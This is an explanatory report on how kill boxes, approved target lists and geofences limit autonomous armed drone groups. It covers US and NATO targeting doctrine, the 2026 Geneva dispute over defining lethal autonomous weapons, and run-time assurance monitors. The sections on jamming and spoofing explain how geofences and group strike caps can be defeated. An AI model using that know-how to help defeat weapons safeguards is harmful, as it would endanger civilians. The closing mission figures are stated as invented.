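# Kill boxes, pre-approved target lists and geofences as limits on autonomous drone groups

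## What are kill boxes, approved target lists and geofences?

Armed forces use kill boxes, approved target lists and geofences to limit an attack before it starts. A kill box is a three-dimensional area in which forces may fire with less coordination than usual for a set period. An approved target list contains the objects and people that a commander has approved for attack. A geofence is a software boundary that a drone must not cross, or outside which it must not release a weapon. Military staffs devised kill boxes and target lists for human crews, while geofences come from civilian technology. A drone group is several uncrewed aircraft that share information and divide one mission among themselves. The arrival of these groups makes all three limits more important, because a commander can send a group to attack without a person approving each strike.

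### How commanders approve targets

The United States publishes much of its targeting doctrine. The main text is *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. It sets out a repeating cycle of six phases: the commander states objectives and guidance, the staff find and rank targets that serve them, analysts compare the means available, the commander assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and the staff assess the result. In principle, planners choose the weapon well after the target, but Berwanger, then a doctrine analyst on the Joint Staff, observes in *Fire for Effect* (2019) that they often arrive with a weapon already in mind.

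Most of the approval happens in the second phase. A staff officer nominates an object, and analysts gather enough intelligence on it to move it to a list of candidates. If the commander sees a high risk of mistaken identity, or of mixed civilian and military use, intelligence agencies can also check the object. This check is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise against requiring it for every candidate because that would overwhelm the agencies. A board then validates the candidate by confirming that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when the military may use force.

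Validating a target does not by itself start an attack. The air, land and naval commanders propose validated targets for a coming period, and their staffs merge these into one ranked list for the overall commander to approve. The draft list may hold more targets than the force can reach, so staff draw a line across it where they expect aircraft and weapons to run out. Priorities and resources shift, so the force may skip targets above the line and attack some below it.

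Rules of engagement can be narrower than the law. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), an American text for military lawyers, gives the example of a government that rules out certain targets or weapons to sway world opinion or limit escalation. Commanders can also use such rules to follow national policy when they cannot reach a higher headquarters. Loss of contact is a more acute problem for a drone that has lost its radio link.

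The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which is planned in advance. Dynamic targeting is for targets that staff found or chose too late to schedule. The 2007 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* introduced both terms to replace "planned" and "immediate". Dynamic targeting has six steps, which air and naval forces call the kill chain: find the object, fix its position and identity, track it, choose a weapon and obtain clearance, engage, and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) allows for missions in which these steps take minutes, compared with hours or days for a planned attack, but still requires the target to be identified and validated. Staff may know less about a dynamic target before the attack than about a planned one, provided they know enough to meet the operational and legal requirements.

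NATO allies do not fully agree on when identification happens. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, Italy says positive identification is part of the execution phase only in dynamic targeting, at the "fix" step. This implies that a planned target has already been identified before execution begins.

The cases most relevant to drones lie near the border between planned and dynamic targeting. An on-call target is one that staff plan to attack without setting a time, because the commander expects to locate it later. This is the nearest precedent for launching a drone group against approved targets whose exact positions nobody yet knows. An unanticipated target is not on any list. Under the 2018 manual, someone must evaluate it before forces attack it, and a drone group that found one mid-mission would have no earlier human decision to rely on.

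### Target lists and no-strike lists

Validated targets go onto one of two lists. Forces may attack targets on the joint target list without special conditions. Targets on the restricted target list carry conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions or a duty to consult a particular agency first. The Joint Chiefs give the example of mobile-phone towers, which the enemy uses but friendly forces may also depend on. Exceeding a restriction requires the agreement of the headquarters that set it.

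Unlike a target list, the no-strike list records hospitals, schools, religious and cultural sites, the embassies of countries outside the conflict, and anything else that international law or the rules of engagement protect. In a reservation to the NATO doctrine, Germany states that an object can be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed object does not always break the law. Protection can also lapse, for instance where the rules of engagement allow forces to defend themselves against fire from a protected site. Staffs therefore update the list continuously, and a copy loaded into a drone at launch can become outdated as soon as the drone is in flight.

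Commanders value a target mainly for its place in a larger system. A single radar may matter little if neighbouring radars can cover its area, and taking one target off a list can make attacks on the rest pointless. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution staffs against "simply servicing a list of targets" instead of pursuing the objectives behind it. American doctrine leaves commanders and their staffs to judge which targets on a list still serve the mission.

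### The kill box

The kill box has a separate origin in the control of airspace and artillery. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces it to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany drew a grid over the map to coordinate attacks by bombers, fighters, helicopters and artillery. In the 1991 Gulf War, aircrews used kill boxes to attack Iraqi ground forces and mobile targets beyond the area where ground commanders controlled air strikes. Each box was about 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) long and somewhat less wide, according to *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008), and pilots known as killer scouts supplied target information and kept the other aircraft apart.

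Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American air command for the region labelled every square of the map a kill box and divided each into nine smaller squares. Aircraft attacked in "open" boxes, where the army kept its shells below an agreed altitude. The term had become a map reference, and a box that was not open could be used for any purpose. For example, a controller might send a crew to one to refuel.

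The first joint manual, in 2005, undid this. From then on commanders were to send aircraft to a kill box only for interdiction, which means attacking enemy forces before they can join the battle. The manual also introduced two types:

- A blue kill box permits fire from the air at targets on the surface, without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up.
- A purple kill box permits the same air attacks and also lets artillery and other surface weapons fire into the area, usually with an altitude limit for the aircraft and a cap on the height of the shells' paths.

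Some officers thought the name too barbaric and wanted another. It stayed.

The new measure ran into a software problem that bears on any plan to hand such limits to machines. The 2005 manual assumed that command software would adopt the measure, but the system that produces the airspace order, from which crews learn who may fly where, never acquired a code for it. According to Fillman and DeFore, nobody recognised the mistake until a review in 2020, after the 2014 and 2018 editions had included instructions that units could not carry out on their equipment. A test in 2021 produced a workable format, but staff at every level still had to track the status of each box by hand. The manual that followed, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, so the public knows the current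 procedures only in outline.

Throughout this history, crews had to identify what they were attacking, and an open kill box, if anything, increased that responsibility. Under the 2019 fire-support manual, crews may attack surface targets in the box without further coordination with the commander who set it up and without terminal attack control, in which a controller clears each aircraft's attack. The crew's own identification may therefore be the last check. Fillman and DeFore note that crews of the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, can also use kill boxes. Those crews do the checking from a ground station.

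Public accounts differ on whether opening a kill box also grants authority to attack. Fandom's *Kill box*, an encyclopaedia entry by volunteers, states that the authority follows automatically. The 2019 manual supports the opposite reading. In it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the kill box "a measure, not a mission", require any fire inside it to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war, and deny that it authorises indiscriminate fire. (The kill box entry in their *Joint Fire Support* (2006) had no such warning.) They place the authority to engage targets with the commander responsible for the area, who may delegate it. No single sentence explicitly separates the box from the authority, but together these passages seem to show that opening a box removes a duty to coordinate, while the authority to attack has to come from a commander's decision.

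The gap can be narrow in practice. The same manual allows a single aircrew to perform every step of the kill chain and hold the authority to engage. Inside an open kill box, that crew does not need anyone else's permission to engage. This already delegates a lot of authority, though to trained people who are accountable for what they do.

### Geofences

Geofences began as civilian software that used satellite positioning to raise an alert when a lorry left its route or a phone came near a shop. Drone makers adapted the idea to keep hobby aircraft away from airports. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, extended its no-fly zones over central Washington after one of its quadcopters crashed in the White House grounds in January 2015. Ten years later it replaced most of its no-fly blocks for American users with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. A geofence is a software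 setting, so whoever controls the software can loosen it.

Military staffs marked no-fire areas on maps long before geofences. Forces may not fire into a no-fire area unless the headquarters that set it approves a particular mission, or an enemy inside it attacks friendly troops who need immediate protection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want staffs to draw up such measures from the no-strike and restricted lists, and warn that civilians may die if they don't. A geofence that keeps drones out of an area applies a similar restriction in software, but the exceptions apply only if somebody has programmed them.

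A geofence that keeps drones inside an area resembles the outer edge of a kill box, but it is part of the drone's software and depends on the drone's estimate of its position. People communicate a kill box through orders, radio calls and status displays, and it works because those who know about it act accordingly. If a commander closes a kill box early, each drone's geofence stays the same until somebody changes it.

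### What a drone group adds

Suppose a commander sends twelve drones against an enemy's air-defence vehicles. The approved target list sets what they may attack, and the geofence sets where. The kill box sets when the area is open for attack and keeps other friendly forces out of the way. These limits don't establish whether the vehicle under a particular drone is an air-defence launcher, or whether destroying it would still serve the purpose of the attack. The enemy may have begun to surrender, for example, or the aircraft the launcher threatened may have turned back.

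With a crew in the cockpit or at a screen, a person can deal with both questions. In a drone group that attacks without further approval, software compares sensor readings with a stored description and divides the tasks among the drones. Analysts may have studied every object on a conventional target list, but the list for such a group may instead contain target categories, such as "air-defence vehicle", which the software matches to objects no human has seen.

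The target set is everything a human has approved for attack before launch, whether as named objects, a group or a category. The approved limits are the target set, the area, the time window and the maximum number of strikes. Retasking is any change after launch to which drone does what, to which target, where or when. It can be trivial, as when one drone takes over the target of another that has crashed, or it can come close to operational discretion, which is the choice, normally a commander's, of which targets serve the mission and whether, when and where to use force on them.

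Governments have been working on rules for such weapons for more than a decade. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets American policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Member states of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, in Geneva since 2014.

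## What does a human decide when approving targets before launch?

A commander who approves targets before launch may approve one radar in one field, or any radar in a district. Both count as human approval, but the second leaves much more of the selection to the machine. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes target selection as the gradual narrowing of a large pool of candidates. The people in charge can stop narrowing at almost any point and leave the rest to software.

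### From one object to anything in an area

The narrowest approval covers one object at known coordinates. People have chosen the object, checked what it is and set where the weapon will go. The drone then flies there and hits that location. In a drone group, software may also choose which drone goes. A weapon that steers by coordinates alone does not check whether the object is still there. US policy, as Sari quotes it, calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

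For bridges or bunkers, approving a list of individual objects is largely the same as approving each one separately. The software sets the order of attack and assigns drones to targets. Target lists often contain more targets than the available munitions can strike, and unless staff ranked the list before launch, the software then also makes the more important choice of which targets to attack. For example, if a group receives an unranked list of forty launchers and can strike twelve, the software selects the twelve.

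A target list is less reliable when the targets can move. A launcher that analysts studied on Tuesday may be somewhere else by Thursday. Sari notes that NATO procedure requires crews to confirm, before they attack, that the object in front of them is the validated target. In a drone group, software has to make this check. A stored description may fit every launcher of the same model, so approving one launcher could work much like approving them all, because the software could confirm the model without confirming that this is the launcher on the list.

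A commander can also approve an attack on a group seen together, such as a convoy. Someone has watched the convoy and judged it to be military, but may not have examined each lorry. The software picks which vehicles to attack. It also has to determine which vehicles belong to the convoy, which can change if the column splits at a junction, overtakes a bus or takes in an ambulance.

With a target category, people approve a description and the machine detects objects that match it. Moyes (2020), in *Target profiles*, describes a process in which sensors produce data, software analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if certain conditions are met, all within an "envelope" of time and space in which no human is engaged. People who write a description of air-defence vehicles have made a general judgement about such vehicles, but not about a particular one in an orchard, because they don't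 know it is there.

The same weapon can be used with either kind of approval. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, gives the example of a missile that can recognise and attack tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a specific tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank itself.

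In Sari's account, who selects the tank in that case depends on what "selection" includes. If it includes the operator's choice of "tank" as a category, the human and the machine share it. If it means only finding an actual tank, the machine does all of it, but only because that definition leaves out the human's contribution. Sari prefers to ask how the operator and the system divide the work. That seems the better question, since "one model of launcher" and "military vehicle" are both categories but leave very different tasks to the software.

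Approval before launch is also more reliable for some categories of target than for others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from those that become military through their purpose or use. Recognising the second kind depends on contextual cues, which the ICRC (2026) says do not suit generalised target profiles. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus still matches the target description after it stops carrying soldiers, when the reason for attacking it no longer applies.

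The widest approval covers anything detected in an area. People choose the place and period, and assume that whatever appears there is hostile. Few modern weapons attack everything they detect, but the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980, comes fairly close. It searches, tracks and fires without operator input, although it evaluates the threat first. Sari points out that weapons of this type have mostly been used against missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. On land the assumption can be wrong, for example when a farmer drives into the area. Opening a kill box does not by itself authorize attacks on everything detected inside it.

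The ranking is rough, because the area and time an approval covers matter as well as its form. If a reconnaissance flight counted exactly one launcher in a valley an hour ago, approving the category "launcher" for that valley is close to approving a single object, but approving it for a whole province for a week could cover any number of launchers.

### The dispute over paragraph 25(a)

In 2026 diplomats in Geneva tried to settle where along this range a weapon becomes a LAWS. The Group of Governmental Experts, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument. Paragraph 25 of its draft defined a LAWS as a set of weapons and other components able to "identify, select and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. But people always specify something about a weapon's targets, so sub-paragraph (a) dealt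 with how much they could specify before the weapon stopped being a LAWS.

The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling Text* by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS kept a weapon within its description of LAWS even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". By June 2026 the Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had replaced this wording with two sentences. One kept a weapon within the description even if a human had designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The other excluded a weapon if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets.

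Delegations argued over the exclusion on 31 August, the first day of the Group's last session. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts with no official status, records the exchanges. Pakistan reminded the room that the paragraph itself neither permitted nor prohibited anything, and France that the law of war covers weapons outside the description too. The stakes were still real, because the limits elsewhere in the text were written for LAWS. The versions differed in what people had to determine before a weapon fell outside:

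| Version | What people must determine |
|---|---|
| Chair, March 2026, as Pakistan recalled it | The specific target or targets |
| Chair, June | The specific target or group of targets |
| Chair, early August | The specific target or *specific group of targets* |
| ICRC, with Panama, Bangladesh and others | The specific target or *group of specific targets* |
| Mexico | The specific target or targets |
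| Brazil | The ICRC's wording, plus the time and circumstances of the engagement |
| Chair, afternoon of 31 August | His early August wording, plus the moment of engagement |

In den Bosch chose his word order deliberately. He argued that "group of specific targets" would treat every member as an individual target, making the word "group" redundant. Under his wording, an officer who has determined a particular convoy does not also have to pick out each lorry.

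The ICRC feared that "group of targets" could mean a class, such as tanks in general. The description would then not cover a weapon that was sent against tanks in general and chose which tank to attack. Switzerland gave the example of all the tanks in a populated area over an extended period. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, Panama and Colombia supported the ICRC's word order, "group of specific targets", and Bangladesh gave the fullest reason for it. Bangladesh argued that a "specific group" might let the system pick individual targets from a broader category, while a "group of specific targets" makes clear that a human has determined each one. In its view, human control should extend to the specific targets, not just the category.

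Pakistan objected on more practical grounds that armed forces define groups of targets by their characteristics. If a group defined that way counted as specific, the exclusion sentence would undo the inclusion sentence and the paragraph would describe very little. Pakistan preferred the March wording. Failing that, it wanted the Group to record that a group determined solely by characteristics did not count as specific.

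Russia read the ICRC's phrase in almost the opposite sense. It worried that a "group of specific targets" could itself become a single target, so that nobody would need to ensure the acquisition of each member. Later that morning, Brazil nonetheless named Russia among the supporters of the ICRC's word order. Delegations that had worked on the text for three years still disagreed this much over four words, so word order alone was unlikely to settle the matter.

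Mexico proposed to drop the group, leaving "the specific target or targets". Its redraft allowed for attacks on several objects, provided the people responsible had determined them. A weapon whose users had only defined the set of targets from which the system would choose was not excluded from the description. (The automatic transcript omits a "not" from the redraft as Mexico read it out, but the explanation makes the meaning clear.) Austria and Switzerland were open to the same wording when Pakistan suggested it. Mexico's draft was probably the clearest, but it was demanding. For the weapon to be excluded, an officer who had watched a column of thirty lorries would have to determine each of them. Turkey had insisted that morning on keeping the exclusion for groups in full.

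Czechia distinguished most plainly between setting parameters or criteria for targets in advance and determining a specific target or group of targets. It said the difference helps to show whether the system itself is identifying and selecting targets. Czechia wanted to avoid automatically covering defensive weapons that must react within seconds, such as missile defences and the active protection systems on armoured vehicles. Its distinction does not obviously achieve that, because a missile defence works from criteria and nobody has determined the particular missile that it will shoot down. Norway saw no harm in including such weapons, since they raise no particular concern about human control.

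A difficulty with lists got less attention. Israel objected that "a set of potential targets", in the inclusion sentence, sounded too much like the specific targets in the exclusion sentence, and wanted the inclusion to refer only to the characteristics of potential targets. This overlap affects the example above of forty launchers and twelve munitions. The exclusion seems to cover that weapon because a human has determined every object on the list, but the inclusion seems to cover it too, because the list is a set of potential targets from which the system will choose.

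The widest form of approval is also hard to classify, because the description required a system to identify, select *and* engage, and a device that fires at whatever trips its sensor arguably identifies nothing. Norway called it a big concession to accept that all three were required. South Africa wanted the stricter wording "positively identify", and Norway replied that weapons unable to positively identify targets were all the more reason for concern.

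### How long an approval lasts

Suppose an officer selects one launcher and sends a drone that can search for it for two days. In that time, the launcher's crew may abandon it or park it beside a clinic. Ireland argued that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the wider the area it covers, and that the exclusion sentence did not account for this. Brazil contrasted fire-and-forget missiles, whose short flights leave the operator fairly well informed about conditions at impact, with munitions that can loiter for hours or days. It said loitering munitions raise effectively the same problems as autonomy, even when they have a specific target.

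That afternoon In den Bosch added "and the moment of engagement" to the exclusion sentence. He had in mind systems that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets. Pakistan took the addition to mean that people would have to determine both the target and the moment, and called it the most important improvement in the text. The United Nations transcript shows that Turkey understood it the same way but opposed it, because a loitering munition would become a LAWS if its operator chose the target but the munition itself determined when to strike. Nigeria feared that the words would widen the exclusion, although an extra condition should narrow it.

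Other objections were practical. Singapore pointed out that nobody can specify in advance exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target, and India made a similar point about cruise missiles. The United Kingdom proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead, with support from Brazil, France and Ukraine. The United States preferred "the timing of the attack", which would require planners to consider time but not to know the exact moment. South Korea doubted that anyone could determine precise circumstances on a battlefield and suggested "anticipated" circumstances.

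Bangladesh raised a different objection, that a commander could arguably satisfy the "moment" test by setting a broad time window and leaving the system to decide when to fire within it. This objection applies directly to a kill box's time window. The word "circumstances" comes closer to addressing Ireland's concern, because a launcher parked beside a clinic is a change of circumstances at any hour. But India asked what determining the circumstances would involve, and it is hard to say how an officer could determine them two days ahead. By the end of the afternoon, the Chair had narrowed the choice to the British and American versions.

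### What the Chair put on record

On 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised report but asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone because it might still change. The next day, hours before adoption, he used a formal session to record how the Group understood the paragraph. Both statements appear in automatic United Nations transcripts.

He kept the phrase "specific group of targets" and explained that it means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people approve only a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage, the weapon still fits the description. When he invited comments, only Turkey spoke, and its only comment on the paragraph was that it was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings.

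The oral understanding let the Chair keep his word order and left the convoy in the exclusion, while giving the ICRC and Pakistan the reading of categories they had asked for. It is weaker than words in the paragraph, and a government could later argue for another reading, but would then have to explain why it did not object at the time.

In den Bosch told the preparatory committee for the convention's November conference that the Group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The number of countries was 128, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the document as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Chair's statement shows that "specific group of targets" was still in the exclusion sentence hours before adoption. The Chair did not mention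 the moment, timing or circumstances of engagement, so his statement does not show which of those words, if any, are in the adopted paragraph.

### A drone group with a category and a box

Suppose a commander gives twelve drones the category "air-defence vehicle", a box ten kilometres across, a window of two hours and a maximum of six strikes. On the Chair's understanding, this drone group is a LAWS because the commander has determined the description and the other limits, but the system determines which vehicles to attack. A smaller box or a shorter window would not change this, since the exclusion requires people to determine the individual targets, however few there are. Even in the valley with a single launcher, the commander would have to approve that launcher, not just its category.

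Splitting the work across several aircraft probably makes no difference either, even if one drone finds the vehicle and another strikes it, so that no single machine does everything in the description. Several delegations wanted the description to cover this arrangement. When the Chair replaced "functionally integrated" with components that "operate together", Pakistan accepted the change on the understanding that it still covered components in separate units, but Bangladesh was less sure that it did.

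It also doesn't matter that the drones are hunting vehicles and not people, because what counted was what a system could do. China had asked for a description limited to systems designed primarily to kill, which might have left out a drone group built to destroy launchers. In his closing statement, recorded in the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch noted that the Group had not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function.

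That emphasis on capability is hard to reconcile with the exclusion sentence, which depends on what people determine for a particular attack. If both apply, the same twelve drones could be a LAWS on Monday, when they are given a target category and a kill box, and fall outside the description on Tuesday, when the commander assigns them six launchers that analysts have individually identified. On Tuesday the software could still decide which drone attacks which launcher, although a strict rule on timing might bring the group back within the description. If the software may also add a seventh launcher because it matches the other six, nobody has determined that target, and the exclusion no longer covers the whole attack.

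## How do limits of area, time and number work, and how much risk do they remove?

An order such as "this box, two hours, six strikes" limits a drone group only if something on board each aircraft stops it from exceeding those limits. Armed forces publish little about how they do this, but civilian engineers publish much more about the limits on survey and delivery drones. An armed drone would need the same basic parts, but an enemy would have good reasons to break them.

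### A boundary with a margin

Geofencing software stores the permitted area as a polygon with a floor and a ceiling, and repeatedly checks the drone's estimated position against these limits. The estimate is never exact and the drone cannot stop instantly, so the software has to react well before the drone reaches the boundary.

NASA's Safeguard, a self-contained unit that attaches to almost any small drone, uses three nested boundaries, which Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. The drone must never cross the outermost one, the hard boundary. The terminate boundary lies inside it at a distance ε, the farthest the drone could travel if its motors lost power at that moment. The warning boundary is further in, at a distance that depends on ε multiplied by a factor greater than 1 that the operator chooses.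 When the drone reaches it, Safeguard alerts the pilot or the autopilot, which still has time to turn. If the drone goes on to reach the terminate boundary, Safeguard can cut the power, and the drone should crash inside the permitted area. The margins change during the flight because ε depends on how the drone is moving.

Regulators ask for similar layers. In *Operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority tells applicants to define a flight volume, a contingency volume and a ground risk buffer, a strip where a failing drone might come down. In *SORA risk assessment*, Finland's transport agency, Traficom, tells operators to allow for inaccurate navigation, imperfect path-keeping, map errors and delays, in time as well as in space.

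A square box of 40 km² is about 6.3 kilometres on each side, and a 200-metre margin inside every edge leaves the drones only about 35 km² to work in. A commander under pressure to find targets may be tempted to draw the box a little larger to make up for the lost space.

### A monitor that can overrule the planner

In most commercial drones, the geofence runs on the same processor as the autopilot and uses the same sensors. Dill and colleagues point out that if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails with it. A drone group's planning software is even more complex than an autopilot, and harder to test in every situation that might arise.

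The usual remedy is called run-time assurance. A small, separate program monitors the complex one and takes over when the drone approaches a limit. The small program can be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, even if they can't check the complex one that way. For Safeguard, NASA's engineers wrote formal specifications of the main functions and proved many of the component calculations mathematically. They also tested the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Where the code and the specification disagreed about whether a point was inside a polygon, they checked that the point lay very close to an edge.

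*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) gives a reason for building such protection into the control loop instead of relying on the planner to choose a safe route. Formal guarantees are hard to obtain for routes that software calculates in real time, whereas a check in the control loop works the same way whether commands come from a pilot or from other software. In a drone group, the planner could then reassign aircraft as often as needed without weakening the fence.

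*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies the idea to aircraft that cannot hover. In its simplest form, a control barrier function h is positive inside the fence and zero on it. The module changes the normal flight controller's commands only when they would break the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant. If h is the distance to the fence and α is 0.1 per second, a drone 500 metres away may approach the fence at up to 50 metres per second, but at 100 metres it may approach at only 10. An aeroplane can't slow down that much, so it has to turn until it is flying almost parallel to the fence. The mathematics guarantees that the aircraft stays inside, provided that the model of the aircraft and the position data are accurate.

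NASA has also flown a monitor that covers more than the fence. Ancel, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, report on 115 flights. In the first 61, the monitor only logged what it would have done. In the other 54, it could command the autopilot. Each hazard had its own response:

| Hazard | Response |
|---|---|
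| Satellite navigation lost, or battery nearly empty | Land immediately |
| Pilot's radio link lost | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Obstacle within about 15 metres | Hover |

Safeguard ran alongside and triggered an immediate landing if a sudden loss of power would have carried the drone across the fence. When several hazards occurred together, the monitor applied the most urgent response, on a ranking from landing (most urgent) to hovering (least urgent).

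The autopilot carried out commands almost at once in nearly all cases. But the tests were fairly easy, because the buildings and crowds existed only in software, a pilot took back control after each intervention, and no enemy was trying to defeat the system. Ancel and colleagues concluded that testing with virtual hazards had verified the design but not fully validated it. A complete version would need its own flight controller, because the tested system worked by sending commands to the autopilot and could do little if the autopilot failed.

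A monitor can check position, time and the number of weapons released because simple equipment can measure each of them separately. But checking whether a vehicle is an air-defence launcher would take a second recognition system, about as complex as the one being checked and probably prone to many of the same errors. Run-time assurance can therefore keep a strike inside the box without making it more likely to hit the right object.

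### Flying inside the box and firing inside it

Drones usually take off outside the kill box and cross ground where they must not attack, so the fence on flight has to enclose a larger area than the fence on weapon release. A drone just inside the edge of the box can hit a vehicle outside it, so the software must check the target's position as well as the drone's before release. The target check is subject to the error in locating the target as well as the drone's navigation error. A moving vehicle may also leave the box between release and impact.

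The two fences also fail differently. To stay inside a flight fence, a drone has to turn or land, which it may not be able to do, while a release fence only requires it to hold fire. A drone that has lost its position cannot reliably stay inside the box, but it can still reliably hold fire if its designers made that the default.

The distinction is less clear for a loitering munition, a single-use drone that waits over an area and then dives into its target, because the aircraft is the weapon. Cutting the motors is a reasonable last resort for a survey drone over an empty field, but doing so on a loitering munition brings down a warhead, so the munition must already have a mechanism to disarm it.

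### Clocks, counts and lost contact

The timer is the most reliable of the limits because an ordinary electronic clock can keep time without satellite or radio signals accurately enough for a mission of a few hours. Designers still have to decide whether the time limit applies to the last weapon release or the last impact, and a commander needs a working communications link to shorten it after launch.

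A cap on strikes is much harder to enforce because it applies to the whole group. Suppose twelve drones carry one weapon each and may make eight strikes between them. Limiting each drone to one strike would not enforce the cap, since the group could still make twelve. The drones have to communicate to keep a shared count. If the group has made four strikes when jamming splits the remaining eight drones into two sets of four, each set's record shows four strikes left. If both sets use all four, the group makes twelve strikes even though every drone has followed its rule.

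The alternative is to assign the eight strikes before launch, one to each of eight drones, and have the other four only search. This cap holds through any loss of contact. However, a drone with permission to strike may find no target while one without permission circles over a launcher. Transferring the permission again requires a reliable link, so a group that can freely retask its drones has a cap that is easier to break.

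A lost-link rule sets what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. In August 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. Dill and colleagues cite it as a well-known example of the danger that assured geofences are meant to prevent. The NASA monitor's rule was to fly to a landing point, but an armed group could also hold fire and wait, or carry on with the attack. Holding fire lets the enemy stop the attack with a jammer, but if the group carries on, the operator can no longer cancel anything and the approved limits are the only control left.

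Even harmless interruptions can change a mission. On one NASA flight, the telemetry signal briefly dropped as the drone neared a virtual building. The engineers expected the monitor to order a hover, but the autopilot's own lost-link routine started first, and the drone turned towards its landing site. The pilot stopped it and waited about a minute for the signal to recover.

### Jamming and bad data

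Jamming can cut off a drone's contact with its operator and its position data at the same time. The NASA software let a drone fly to the landing point only while the autopilot reported that navigation was working. If navigation failed, the only response that was always available was to land on the spot. A military drone that did this might land in a village with its weapon.

Ancel and colleagues set the failure level for satellite navigation at six satellites and ten metres of horizontal uncertainty. This test should catch plain jamming, but it may not catch spoofing, in which an enemy transmits false navigation signals, because the receiver still appears to have plenty of satellites. The drone then stays within its geofence according to its receiver, but the actual area it is confined to has shifted. Spoofing can also fool a monitor with its own satellite receiver and every other drone nearby.

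Safeguard's designers planned for a second source of position data and tested one that used small transmitters on the ground. An attacking force can seldom install those in enemy territory. Drones can also estimate their position from their own measured acceleration, but the error grows the longer they fly without an outside fix. The safety margin has to grow with the error, and a fence that was adequate at the start of a mission may be too loose by the end.

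The monitor also depends on the boundaries loaded before launch. If staff enter the wrong coordinates for a hospital, even a perfectly reliable monitor will protect the wrong building, so Dill and colleagues treat the accuracy, timeliness and traceability of boundary data as part of the safety system.

Drones seem to leave their areas rarely in peacetime. The CAA's *COR* sets out the British containment requirements. At its lowest level of assurance, an operator can show either that no probable single failure would take the drone outside its volume or that the chance of it leaving is below one in 1,000 per flight hour. DCRO's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), from a trade association of Dutch drone operators, argues that the real rate is about one in 100,000 per flight hour. That figure may be too low, because the association has an interest in lighter rules and collected the data from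 its members and from manufacturers. If twelve drones fly for 45 minutes each, or nine flight hours in total, the chance that any of them leaves its area is about 0.9 per cent at the British limit and 0.009 per cent at the Dutch rate.

Escapes are rare because, as Traficom explains, several things have to go wrong in turn. The operator loses control, the drone fails to crash inside its area or the buffer, the containment measures fail, and the drone flies on into the area beyond the buffer. If these failures are independent, their combined probability is very small. But a jammer can cause several of them at once, on all twelve drones, so civil escape rates are a poor guide to how often drones would escape on a battlefield.

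### An invented mission

This example, in which the mission and all figures are invented, shows how much risk remains if the fence, timer and counter all work perfectly. A commander sends 12 drones, each with one weapon, to attack air-defence vehicles, and limits them to a 40 km² box, 45 minutes and eight strikes.

The box also contains look-alikes, meaning vehicles similar enough to launchers that the software has to judge them. Some are there at the start and others drive in later. If the drones examine each one once, the expected number of false matches is

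(A·d + r·A·T)·p

where A is the area in km², d is the number of look-alikes per km² at the start, r is the number that arrive per km² per hour, T is the time in hours, and p is the chance that the software mistakes a look-alike for a target.

With d = 2, r = 1 and p = 0.005, the drones examine 80 look-alikes that were already there and 30 new arrivals. The expected number of false matches is 110 × 0.005, or 0.55. If the errors are independent, software that correctly rejects 99.5 per cent of look-alikes would still pick out at least one wrong vehicle in about 42 per cent of missions (1 − e^(−0.55)).

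| Change to the mission | Look-alikes examined | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 0.55 | 42% |
| Half the area (20 km²) | 55 | 0.28 | 24% |
| A third of the time (15 minutes) | 90 | 0.45 | 36% |
| Nine hours | 440 | 2.2 | 89% |
| 50 look-alikes per km² | 2,030 | 10.15 | Over 99.9% |

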